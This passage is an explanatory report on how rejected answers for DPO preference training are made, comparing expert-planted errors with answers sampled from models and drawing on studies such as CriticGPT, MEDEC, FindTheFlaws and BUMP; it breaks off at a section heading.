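# Making rejected answers for preference training: expert corruption of correct answers compared with sampling from the model

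## What is a preference pair, and where can the rejected answer come from?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes by predicting one fragment of text (a token) after another. Preference training is a late stage in making one. Developers show the model two answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and adjust the model to favour that one. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair, in which the better answer is called the chosen answer and the worse one the rejected answer.

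A developer can produce the rejected answer by putting an error into a correct answer, which gives a corrupted rejection. Or the developer can let a model answer the prompt normally and keep an answer found to be worse by a person, a scoring program or a check against an answer key, which gives a sampled rejection. The choice affects which mistakes appear in the training data and whether experts spend their time writing errors or recognising them.

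Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers and train the model to give them a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use bad answers, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid.

A preference pair supplies the missing bad example by putting a rejected answer next to a chosen one. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one. Both may be right, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the pair. Developers who make the rejected answer by corrupting a correct one aim for a narrower kind of pair, in which the chosen answer is right and the rejected answer is wrong.

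### Direct preference optimisation

The older way of using preference pairs has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a second model that scores answers as people would, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves. Their method, DPO for short, makes the following quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

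$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad g(y)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected answer (l for "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.
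- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that normally dates from the end of supervised fine-tuning.
- $g(y)$ is the gain of answer $y$: how far the logarithm of its probability has risen since training began, or fallen if the number is negative.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. It controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference model.
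- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Before the first training step both gains are 0, so the loss on every pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the chosen answer becomes about 7 times as probable (its log probability rises by 2) while the rejected one becomes about 20 times less probable (its log probability falls by 3), the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss on that pair is 0.47. If the two changes were swapped, the loss would be 0.97. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes, so it would also be 0.47 if the chosen answer's log probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 6, even though the model had become less likely to give the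 chosen answer.

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is stronger the more wrongly the model ranks the two. It starts at half its maximum and weakens as the model ranks the chosen answer further above the rejected one, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

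The formula also shows why the answers have to come in pairs. In the older method, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the answer's gain under the ideal model, plus $\beta\ln Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. Finding $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer, which takes far too much computation. DPO uses the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation,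 which needs no matched pairs and learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable.

Nothing in the DPO loss refers to truth, and nothing refers to the origin of $y_l$. Any text can fill that slot.

### On-policy and off-policy

Researchers classify answers by origin using two terms from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions (here, the model that writes the text). An answer is on-policy if the model in training produced it and off-policy if it came from any other source. In the strict sense, an answer stops being on-policy as soon as training changes the model. Ordinary DPO cannot meet that standard because it trains on answers that developers collected beforehand. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes it as an offline method, and describes online variants that draw new answers during training.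 People who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert, for example, counts data as on-policy if it comes from the current family of models.

Whether an answer is on-policy depends on which model is being trained. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, answers from the model aya-3B are on-policy when used to train aya-3B itself, but off-policy when the same kind of data is used to train another model, EuroLLM-9B.

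A second definition is based on an answer's probability, regardless of who wrote it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. An expert's sentence could therefore count as on-policy if the model might well have written it. The two definitions mostly agree. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared them on 2,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, using two answers from the model itself and two from elsewhere. Depending on the model, its own answer had the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of the comparisons. In the rest, the outside answer was more probable, and an expert who knows a model's habits might try to write answers of that kind.

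### Four sources, one wrong dose

A rejected answer can be a correct answer that an expert, a script or a language model has corrupted, or it can come from the model in training or another model. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg and a drug's dose is 5 mg per kg. The chosen answer is "The dose is 5 mg per kg and the patient weighs 70 kg. 5 × 70 = 350, so give 350 mg." The rejected answers below are invented, but each is the kind of answer its source could plausibly produce.

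| Source | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Expert corrupts the answer | "The dose is 5 mg per kg and the patient weighs 70 lb, which is 31.8 kg. 5 × 31.8 = 159, so give 159 mg." |
| Script corrupts the answer | "The dose is 5 mg per kg and the patient weighs 70 kg. 5 × 70 = 350, so give 3,500 mg." |
| Language model corrupts the answer | "The dose is 5 mg per kg and the patient weighs 70 kg. 5 × 70 = 375, so give 375 mg." |
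| Model in training answers freely | "At 5 mg per kg this patient would need 350 mg. The maximum single dose is 300 mg, so give 300 mg." |
| Smaller model answers freely | "Divide the weight by the dose: 70 ÷ 5 = 14. The patient needs 14 mg." |

The expert's version confuses kilograms with pounds when reading the weight, though its arithmetic is correct. A pharmacist would recognise this error as a real hazard, and it would leave the patient with less than half the dose. Choosing such an error takes knowledge of the work. Experts more often correct errors than introduce them. In one group of methods that Yang and colleagues review, the model answers first, and an expert, human or AI, then finds and corrects the errors. The corrected text becomes the chosen answer, and the model's original answer becomes the rejected one.

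The script had no medical knowledge and only multiplied the last number by ten, so the working still shows 350. A language model can carry the error through the sentence and follow instructions about what to get wrong. The prompt in *SeaPO* (2025) gives a language model a question, an answer and the description of an error, and asks for a revised answer that contains the error. *SALUTE* (2026), a project on language models for the defence domain, asks instead for a fresh answer that is fluent but worse than the accepted one in one or two subtle ways. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, the model edits a few tokens of a correct mathematical solution to introduce a mistake. Although a model wrote the errors, this report counts such answers as corrupted rejections because the model was asked to make them.

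The model produced the 300 mg answer without being asked to make a mistake. It did the sum correctly, then applied a limit that wasn't in the question. DPO originally used this kind of sampling. Rafailov and colleagues describe drawing two answers from the reference model for each prompt and having people label the better one. If a question has a single checkable result, an answer key can replace the people.

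The smaller model's answer is cruder. A stronger model would probably never divide where it should multiply, so the pair reflects a wide gap in ability rather than one well-placed flaw. Several recent projects create this gap deliberately. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model learns from the difference in quality between two answers, even when neither is especially good. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report applies this idea to a model that gained nothing more from imitating good answers alone, by pairing those answers with much worse ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data includes 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B, roughly one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. Lambert notes that the team behind SmolLM 3, another open model,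 independently arrived at the same pairing. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also describes DPO on data of this type.

One way to label such pairs is to assume that the larger model's answer is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that this rule matched the preferences of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, 80.5% of the time. On a question as easy as the dosing one, the small model might well answer 350 mg, and the rule would then reject a correct answer. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) also draws its rejected answers from a weak model, but it compares each one with a reference answer and does not use the correct ones as rejections.

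### A known label or the model's own error

When someone makes a rejected answer by corrupting a correct one, nobody has to judge the finished pair, provided that the original answer was right and the edit made it wrong. A script that changed a correct dose of 350 mg to 0.35 g, for example, would leave the dose correct. But the person making the pair doesn't know whether the model would ever make that mistake. Suppose the model in training would write 3,500 mg once in a million attempts and 300 mg once in ten. Eliminating the first error would not reduce the second unless the lesson carried over from one mistake to the other. Very small edits can also be a problem, because Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO has little to learn from when the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same.

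When a rejected answer is sampled from the model in training, its mistake is clearly relevant, because the model has just made it. But someone still has to recognize it. The 300 mg answer looks careful, and a hurried reader might prefer it to the correct one. An answer key would reject it because the total is wrong. But if the drug had a 300 mg limit, the key would reject the safer answer, and only a person who knew the drug could tell. Human judges and reward models also rank some pairs the wrong way round.

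Yang and colleagues argue against making rejected answers by inserting hallucinations. They work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and they define hallucinations as statements that the image does not support. They argue that inserted hallucinations do not originate from the model, so training on them raises the probability of the correct description without finding the model's own false descriptions or reducing them much. Their formal analysis covers chosen answers to which the reference model gives almost no probability, not inserted errors in rejected answers. Their objection to those errors rests on where the errors come from, and it would be much weaker if they resembled the model's own. They also criticize sampling, because when a model writes both answers, both may contain the same hallucination, and comparing them will not reveal it.

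Training can also combine these sources. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* trains on pairs with planted errors and on pairs of sampled correct and incorrect solutions.

### An early mixed pipeline: Llama 3

Meta combined three ways of making preference pairs when it trained Llama 3 to work with images, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. In the first, human annotators compared two answers from a pool of Meta's best recent models, which the team updated every week, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Annotators could also correct inaccuracies in the chosen answer, because accuracy is especially important in vision tasks. Meta kept this step optional because careful editing reduced the number of pairs.

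For the second, a text-only language model introduced "subtle but meaningful errors" into conversations from the supervised fine-tuning data by swapping objects, changing their attributes or making a calculation wrong. The edited conversation became the rejected answer and the original became the chosen one. The report doesn't separately explain why the team used these pairs in DPO, but it does explain a similar method used to train the reward model. There, the team altered numbers or visible text in the rejected answers so that the reward model would learn to judge answers by what the image showed.

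The third source of rejected answers was a by-product of collecting worked explanations for fine-tuning. The team sampled several answers to a question with a known result, checked them with simple rules or a language model as judge, and kept the best. The leftovers could serve as rejected answers, and the team's stated reason for using them was to have negatives that were more on-policy. Some leftovers were correct, because the team also discarded correct answers when so few attempts at a question succeeded that the explanations were suspect, or when the reward model ranked other answers higher.

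Meta was also concerned about off-policy data in the human rankings, and dropped older batches once they no longer matched the current model, for instance after the base model changed. After each round, human evaluators preferred the DPO model to the fine-tuned model it had started from. The report's account of the vision training doesn't compare the three sources, so we can't tell how much the planted errors, the leftovers and the human rankings each contributed to the improvement.

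## How do experts turn a correct answer into a wrong one?

An expert starts with a correct answer, chooses an error, edits the answer to include it, and writes down what changed and why it is wrong. No public preference dataset appears to contain rejected answers that experts made this way, and there seems to be no published test of what a model learns from them.

The closest evidence on how experts do this comes from three projects in which people planted errors for purposes other than preference training. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code to train a model that reviews code. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim et al., 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, just over half of them with an error, for testing whether models and doctors can find medical mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) collects flawed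 solutions in several fields for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

### The work step by step

The expert first makes sure that the original answer is right. MEDEC's annotators checked each exam question before using it and dropped those with mistakes or ambiguous information. For the science questions in FindTheFlaws, a language model rearranged published explanations into numbered steps, and specialists then checked the result. They revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 solutions, nearly a quarter. OpenAI's contractors edited ChatGPT's answers, which could already contain mistakes. Such answers might be good enough for a preference pair, but the pair doesn't train the model to avoid a mistake that appears in both answers.

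Next, the expert chooses a real mistake that still looks plausible. Recchia and colleagues asked their science experts for flaws that could fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet. The flawed solution also had to reach a wrong answer, and other specialists should be able to agree on the step where it first went wrong. The team changed the answer options of 19 multiple-choice questions, most often because the experts felt they couldn't build a good deceptive argument for any of the existing wrong options.

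Experts who can put an error anywhere may keep choosing the same places. *BugGen* (2025), which describes an automated system for planting faults in hardware designs, reports that engineers who plant faults by hand favour the parts of a design they know best. Existing checks already concentrate on those parts, so the resulting data is of little use for the neglected ones.

When the expert edits the answer, a single error may require several changes to the text. In the dosing example above, reading 70 kg as 70 lb changed the weight, the multiplication and the final dose. If the expert had changed only the weight, the answer would have contradicted itself, and a reader could have rejected it without any medical knowledge. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical AI evaluation in which a language model plants the errors, therefore counts clinical errors instead of changed words. A second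 model lists every difference between the two versions and rejects the edit unless it contains exactly one clinical error.

Finally, the expert records the error. OpenAI's contractors wrote an explanation of each bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code. For each flawed science solution, FindTheFlaws gives the number of the step with the first error. A second reader can then check the error without searching for it, though its location can be disputed. Recchia and colleagues showed a language model the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and asked it where the first error was. Its answer matched the recorded location for 74% of the science solutions and 93% of those based on TheoremQA, a collection of mostly mathematical and technical problems.

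The record stays outside the preference pair, where it can help people check the data or count how often each type of error occurs.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to help people grade other models' answers. It takes a question and an answer, and writes comments attached to quoted passages of the answer.

Training such a critic on unaltered answers is difficult. Many answers have no serious problem. The person grading the critiques may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, and may miss an important bug if every critique misses it. Planting a bug helps because the grader then knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

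The contractors came from the same pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They edited ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, inserting subtle bugs and explaining each one. OpenAI gave them access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries. This test was fairly lenient, since a bug could pass even if the critic caught it twice, and the team didn't strictly enforce it. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that collecting bugs this way made them noticeably subtler and harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. The team updated the critic twice during the work, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

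To check whether planting bugs left an obvious trace, such as a change in style, the team trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models struggled and larger ones did steadily better, which makes an obvious trace unlikely. The test doesn't show whether the larger models were recognising the bugs themselves or subtler signs of tampering.

After planting a bug, the contractor rated four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the team assembled the fourth from the contractor's own bug descriptions. Contractors tended to overrate the critique based on their own notes, but occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful. The team trained the critic on these ratings using the older two-step method, which trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning.

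The preferences in this study were between critiques of the same code. OpenAI used the data to train a critic and did not use the original and tampered programs as chosen and rejected answers in DPO. We don't know from this work whether training on the planted bugs would have helped a model write better code.

#### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

The team tested the critics on bugs that contractors had inserted and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced on its own. The natural bugs came from programming answers that an earlier reviewer had rated poorly, citing a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. Part of that difference comes from how the team collected the bugs. The test set included only natural bugs that somebody had already noticed, while contractors designed the inserted ones to escape notice.

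Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs. The critic's advantage over ChatGPT was also greater on inserted bugs. Without an additional search procedure that helps it write longer critiques, the critic left out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. A model trained on inserted bugs may therefore improve only on the mistakes that experts thought of.

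However, critics trained only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code did far worse on both kinds of bug. GPT-4 scored this comparison in place of the human evaluators. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement between contractors was the cause, since contractors gave more consistent ratings when they had a known bug to refer to. If so, the benefit of planting bugs came largely from making critiques easier to grade. The result may not apply to DPO on pairs of programs, which has no critiques to grade.

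In a further experiment with harder natural mistakes, the researchers sampled many solutions to competition programming problems, then showed contractors one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Comments from an early critic did not help them significantly, apparently because the critic couldn't spot the bugs. Natural errors are therefore not always easy to spot, especially when the problem is near the limit of what the model can solve.

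McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models naturally make. They suggest training models to insert the bugs instead of paying people to do it, because the results might look more like a model's usual output.

### Putting errors into clinical texts

Ben Abacha and colleagues worked with eight medical annotators and five types of error: diagnosis, management (the next step in a patient's care), treatment, drug therapy, and the organism causing a disease. They chose these types after reviewing the most common question topics on medical board exams. Each text is either correct or contains one error. *MEDIC* (2024), an evaluation of language models for clinical use, lists the single-error design as a limitation of the benchmark.

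The texts come from two sources, and the annotators used a different method for each. For the larger set of 3,360 texts, four annotators with medical backgrounds used multiple-choice exam questions. One question describes a newborn with swelling and tenderness over the left collarbone. The right answer is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt, and the wrong options include surgery and an MRI scan. The annotators worked the right answer into the story to make a correct note. To make an incorrect one, they put a wrong option in the middle or at the end, so the exam's writers had in effect already chosen the errors. The annotators also checked that the automatically rewritten text was faithful to the original.

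An inferior exam option isn't always a mistake when it appears in a note. In one text, a woman has stomach pain, a feeling of a lump in the throat and a low blood count, and the note records that she has had a test for blood in the stool. According to the answer key, she should have had an endoscopy. One doctor who reviewed the note found no error, and another objected to something else. The stool test may be a worse choice, but that is hard to see without the exam's question about the best next step. A preference pair would include the endoscopy version for comparison.

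The other 488 texts are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Four medical students put errors into 244 of them and left the rest unchanged. For each error, software marked medical terms in the note, and a student replaced one of these terms, or another passage they selected, with a similar but wrong concept. A tool that combined a medical vocabulary with a language model could suggest replacements, but it had no access to the note, and the student made the final choice. Every error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it in writing.

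The contradiction rule makes a planted error easier to verify, because the evidence is in the note. It also rules out some realistic mistakes. A wrong dose would not qualify if the note contained nothing else about the drug, although the error could be just as dangerous.

Two doctors then looked for errors in 569 of the 925 test texts, without seeing the answers. Several language models did the same for all 925. The table shows how often each doctor and model correctly judged whether a text contained an error, and how often each identified the sentence with the error or correctly reported that there was no error.

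| Reader | Error present or not: exam texts | Error present or not: hospital notes | Right sentence: exam texts | Right sentence: hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81% | 76% | 77% | 42% |
| Doctor 2 | 69% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 73% | 58% | 69% | 48% |

Just over half of the test texts contain an error, so guessing would give about 50% on the first task. Over the whole test, the two doctors correctly judged whether a text contained an error 80% and 72% of the time, compared with 70% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. o1-preview found more than 90% of the errors of each type, but it also reported errors in many correct texts.

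The scores don't show that one construction method makes harder errors than the other. Doctor 1 and o1-preview did worse on the hospital notes, while Doctor 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better. The original texts also differ, and Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have benefited because the exam texts were public. The doctors' scores do show the value of recording an error when somebody plants it, because a fair number of the labels would have been wrong if either doctor had been asked to find the errors afterwards.

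*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to ten error types and three languages. The dataset has 2,506 texts, according to *MedGuards* (2026), a project on finding and correcting medical errors that also uses MEDEC. Most of the errors are again wrong exam options, and language models helped turn the questions into clinical narratives. The exams had no examples of some error types, including anatomy and epidemiology in English, so practising clinicians contributed real cases. Two clinicians then reviewed every text. In the English test set, 7.5% of the texts were labelled with the wrong error type, and most of those labels confused management with treatment.

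### Which FindTheFlaws errors are deliberate?

Recchia and colleagues compiled five datasets. In three, a language model deliberately introduced flaws, with varying amounts of human revision. The other two contain model-written answers in which experts looked for flaws.

| Dataset | Source of the flaws | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | Deliberate: a GPT-4 model drafted misleading solutions | Experts modified 165 drafts and accepted 33 |
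| Modified TheoremQA (mostly mathematics and technical subjects) | Deliberate: a GPT-4 model corrupted expert-written solutions | Reviewers checked and revised them, keeping 95 |
| Python650 (code) | Deliberate: GPT-4 inserted bugs into correct human-written programs | Two programmers judged each program |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | Found: GPT-4 answered exam questions | Two clinicians evaluated each answer |
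| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | Found: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for opposite answers | Two or three experts marked each sentence |

GPQA Diamond Plus comes closest to expert corruption, and Recchia and colleagues compare their approach to OpenAI's. But a model drafted every flawed solution, and the experts mainly edited the drafts. These solutions also argue for a different answer, so they may differ from the correct solution in much more than a single step. For Modified TheoremQA, the model corrupted the expert's own solution, so the reviewers started with a closer copy. They discarded questions where the model had failed to produce a reasonable error. In four of the remaining cases, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer.

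For Python650, the team ran each altered program on test cases to confirm that it failed. It then kept only the programs that GPT-4 wrongly judged to be correct, even though the model could write such bugs itself. The dataset also includes GPT-4's arguments for and against each program, which the programmers checked for mistakes too. Some arguments were naturally flawed, while others came from prompts that told GPT-4 to defend a particular verdict.

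The errors in CELS are not entirely spontaneous either. The models had to argue for both options on each question, including the wrong one, though they weren't told to insert a particular error. Adversarial MedQA is closer to ordinary sampling because GPT-4 was just trying to answer the questions. The team selected 255 questions that it got wrong and 64 that it got right.

Experts struggled with those medical answers. In 97 of the 319 cases, neither clinician reached the official answer, so the team set these questions aside as unreliable. On the remaining questions, other clinicians identified only 44% of the flawed answers. Expectations may also have affected the reviews. Partway through, the team told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before that and 58% afterwards, while the others' agreement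 rates barely changed.

Models had less difficulty with the deliberate errors. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, identified 98% of the buggy programs in Python650 as faulty, even though the team had picked bugs that GPT-4 missed. It also identified 96% of the flawed science solutions, but it wrongly rejected 45% of the correct ones. It identified 78% of the flawed medical answers. The fields and selection rules differ too much for these figures to show that deliberate errors are easier to detect, but the Python650 result does show that a newer generation of models can easily detect bugs that an older one missed.

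### Time and pay

Of the 20 experts who worked on GPQA Diamond Plus, 17 had a PhD in a field relevant to their questions, and the other three had a master's degree or had completed part of a PhD. For Adversarial MedQA, the team recruited mainly doctors licensed in the UK.

None of the three projects reports how long experts took to plant errors or what they earned. The available times are all for reviewing. OpenAI's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of a program, and the clinicians in FindTheFlaws reported a median of 29 minutes per question. Planting an error might be quicker because the expert doesn't have to search for one, but the expert does have to devise an error that will deceive other people.

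### Who makes the rejected answers in other fields?

There appears to be no public preference dataset in law, finance, code or language teaching in which experts made the rejected answers by corrupting the chosen ones. This is less certain for medicine, and companies may have unpublished datasets of this kind. In the published work, a language model usually inserts the errors, and any experts involved either check the results or write the good answers.

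The closest example is a dataset of more than 43,000 Chinese legal questions for DPO, described in *From Query to Counsel* (2026). A language model wrote the rejected answers, following instructions to introduce subtle flaws such as a reference to the wrong statute or a conclusion without legal support. Licensed legal professionals reviewed all the answers, so they influenced the quality of the errors without having to invent them. The rejected answers in the training set are about a quarter shorter than the chosen ones, so a model might learn to notice length instead of the legal mistakes. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) instead makes pairs for training a reward model by sampling six answers per question from two models. GPT-5.2 scores them against a reference answer, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

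In medicine, *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a much larger automated effort. GPT-4o wrote a "marginally wrong" alternative for each of 130,852 answers, with an error type chosen at random from a list of twelve. Some types, such as factual inaccuracy and flawed logic, make an answer incorrect. Others, such as spelling mistakes and excessive length, only make it less pleasant to read, so a model trained on this data learns about style as well as medicine.

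Instructions for planting errors can be detailed. In *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (2026), which tests models on financial questions in different cultural settings, a language model writes wrong answers with two or three errors each. The errors must concern the financial content, such as who is liable or which legal principle applies. Mismatched numbers and sentences that contradict each other are too superficial. The wrong answer must also match the correct one in length and tone. The project created these answers for a benchmark, not for preference training.

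Recent projects use models to insert bugs into code. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) fine-tunes a model to do this on 10,310 pairs of human-written programs. Each pair contains two similar attempts by the same person at the same task, one accepted and one rejected for giving the wrong answer, so the model can learn from mistakes that programmers didn't make on purpose. *Tricky²* (2026) has GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model add one bug at a time to existing programs and report its type and exact position. According to the paper, naturally occurring model errors would be more realistic, but collecting enough of them isn't feasible.

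The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes its pairs for teaching a model to follow instructions as "constructed and annotated manually", without specifying how. People may have corrupted good answers, but they could equally have written both answers separately or edited bad ones until they were good.

Experts can instead write the accepted answer, as they did for 4,899 of the 5,386 preference pairs (91%) in the dataset described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026). Several models supplied the rejected answers. A deliberately wrong answer is useful mainly as a contrast to the right one, but a good answer can be used in supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, and it can be paired with the failures of several models.

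## Which errors should be put in?

An expert who corrupts a single answer can use whatever mistake suits it. Over thousands of answers, choosing errors this way can produce a dataset with many wrong numbers and hardly any missed side effects. An error taxonomy, a defined list of error types, helps a team prevent this. The team can decide how common each type should be, assign a type to each answer before anyone edits it, and count the types afterwards to see which are scarce. For the dosing question in the first section, the list might include misread units, arithmetic slips and invented dose limits. A team worried mainly about units could ask for three misread units for every arithmetic slip.

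A written list also makes gaps easier to notice. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a project on code completion, has four types of false completion, and its limitations section lists real mistakes that none of them covers, such as counting one step too many or too few. *HAD* (2025) lists 11 types for training models to detect unsupported statements. But its detectors are built to find one faulty passage per text, and real outputs often contain several, sometimes of different types. A team therefore has to decide how many errors an answer should contain as well as which ones.

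### Where the types come from

One source of errors is a log of the model's own failures. For *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on correct worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and logged the mistakes they still made. They then wrote a script that produces six types of error based on those mistakes. Half of the errors it puts into addition steps are faulty carries, and the rest change one or two digits or shift the result by a random amount. They adjusted the error frequencies to maximize one model's accuracy after training, and left that model out of the later tests. Such a log contains errors the model really makes, but it goes out of date when the model changes.

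Records of professionals' mistakes, such as hospital incident reports or audit findings, could also supply errors with known consequences. But models may not make the same errors. A tired nurse might misread a colleague's handwriting, while a language model might cite a guideline that doesn't exist. No public preference dataset appears to have an error taxonomy based on such records. The bug-planting model in the previous section comes closest, because it learned from programmers' failed attempts.

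A designer can also write the list of errors from general knowledge or adapt one from earlier research. This is quick, and the list can include dangerous mistakes nobody has seen the model make, but it may also include mistakes the model would never make.

### Assigned errors and free choice

The best evidence on leaving the choice to annotators comes from *BUMP* by Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), a set of 889 pairs of news summaries built to test automatic metrics that score how faithful a summary is to its article. Non-expert workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, changed each summary as little as possible to introduce exactly one error. The altered summary had to be grammatical, plausible and about as informative as the original. The team added the last rule after a pilot in which some workers only added or deleted sentences.

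In the first task, the team asked workers to write seven incorrect versions of each of 100 summaries, one for each error type in its taxonomy. The types depend on which part of the statement is wrong and whether the wrong information appears elsewhere in the article (an intrinsic error) or comes from outside it (an extrinsic error). In the second task, workers who had not taken the first task's qualification test altered another 100 summaries in any way they liked. The team then sorted those errors into the same types.

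The examples below are all about an article reporting that the US regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. The article also mentions a COVID-19 vaccine. The first four examples come from the workers' instructions, and the other three are invented to match the definitions.

| Error type | Example | Assigned | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb or event, intrinsic | The FDA *produced* the vaccine | 116 (17%) | 17 (9%) |
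| Verb or event, extrinsic | The FDA *rejected* the vaccine | 76 (11%) | 28 (14%) |
| Entity, intrinsic | The FDA approved the *COVID-19* vaccine | 128 (18%) | 28 (14%) |
| Entity, extrinsic | The FDA approved the *SARS* vaccine | 115 (17%) | 62 (32%) |
| Time or place, intrinsic | The approval came in *2014* | 82 (12%) | 22 (11%) |
| Time or place, extrinsic | The approval came in *2017* | 78 (11%) | 33 (17%) |
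| Pronoun or other reference | The FDA approved the vaccine after *she* passed the trials | 98 (14%) | 1 (1%) |
| Other | | 0 | 5 (3%) |
| Total | | 693 | 196 |

When workers could choose which errors to insert, 63% of their errors used information from outside the article, compared with 39% in the assigned task. Nearly a third were extrinsic entity errors, and only one involved a pronoun or other reference. A preference dataset made this way would have almost no examples of reference errors, even if the model often made them. Only five of the freely chosen errors fell outside the seven listed types, so the list seems to cover the mistakes that people think of, though models may make others.

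Assigning types didn't produce even numbers either. Ma and colleagues requested each type 100 times, but workers supplied the wrong type in 16% of cases. Many counted a changed quantity as an error of time or place. Others were asked for something that wasn't in the article but used a word that was. The team checked every edit by hand and corrected the labels.

The free errors may also have been subtler. To illustrate the difference, Ma and colleagues chose an article about thieves who entered a vault through an elevator shaft shared by several businesses. A worker with an assigned error type changed "elevator shaft" to "staircase", and nine of the twelve metrics scored the original summary higher. A worker with a free choice changed the "communal" elevator to a "private" one, and only four metrics scored the original higher. Across the whole dataset, most metrics did somewhat worse on the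 free errors, but the best one did almost equally well on both kinds. A team making preference pairs could assign types for most of the edits, so that rare types are included, and leave the rest free.

A summarisation model assigned most of the altered summaries a lower probability than the summaries it wrote itself, so they are less on-policy by the probability-based definition in the first section. But the errors may not explain the lower probability, since nearly all of the wording came from the original summaries, which the model hadn't written either.

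The workers received $0.50 per edit, or $15 an hour, which implies that each edit took about two minutes. An expert would presumably need longer to put a convincing error into a technical answer.

### Two lists for preference training

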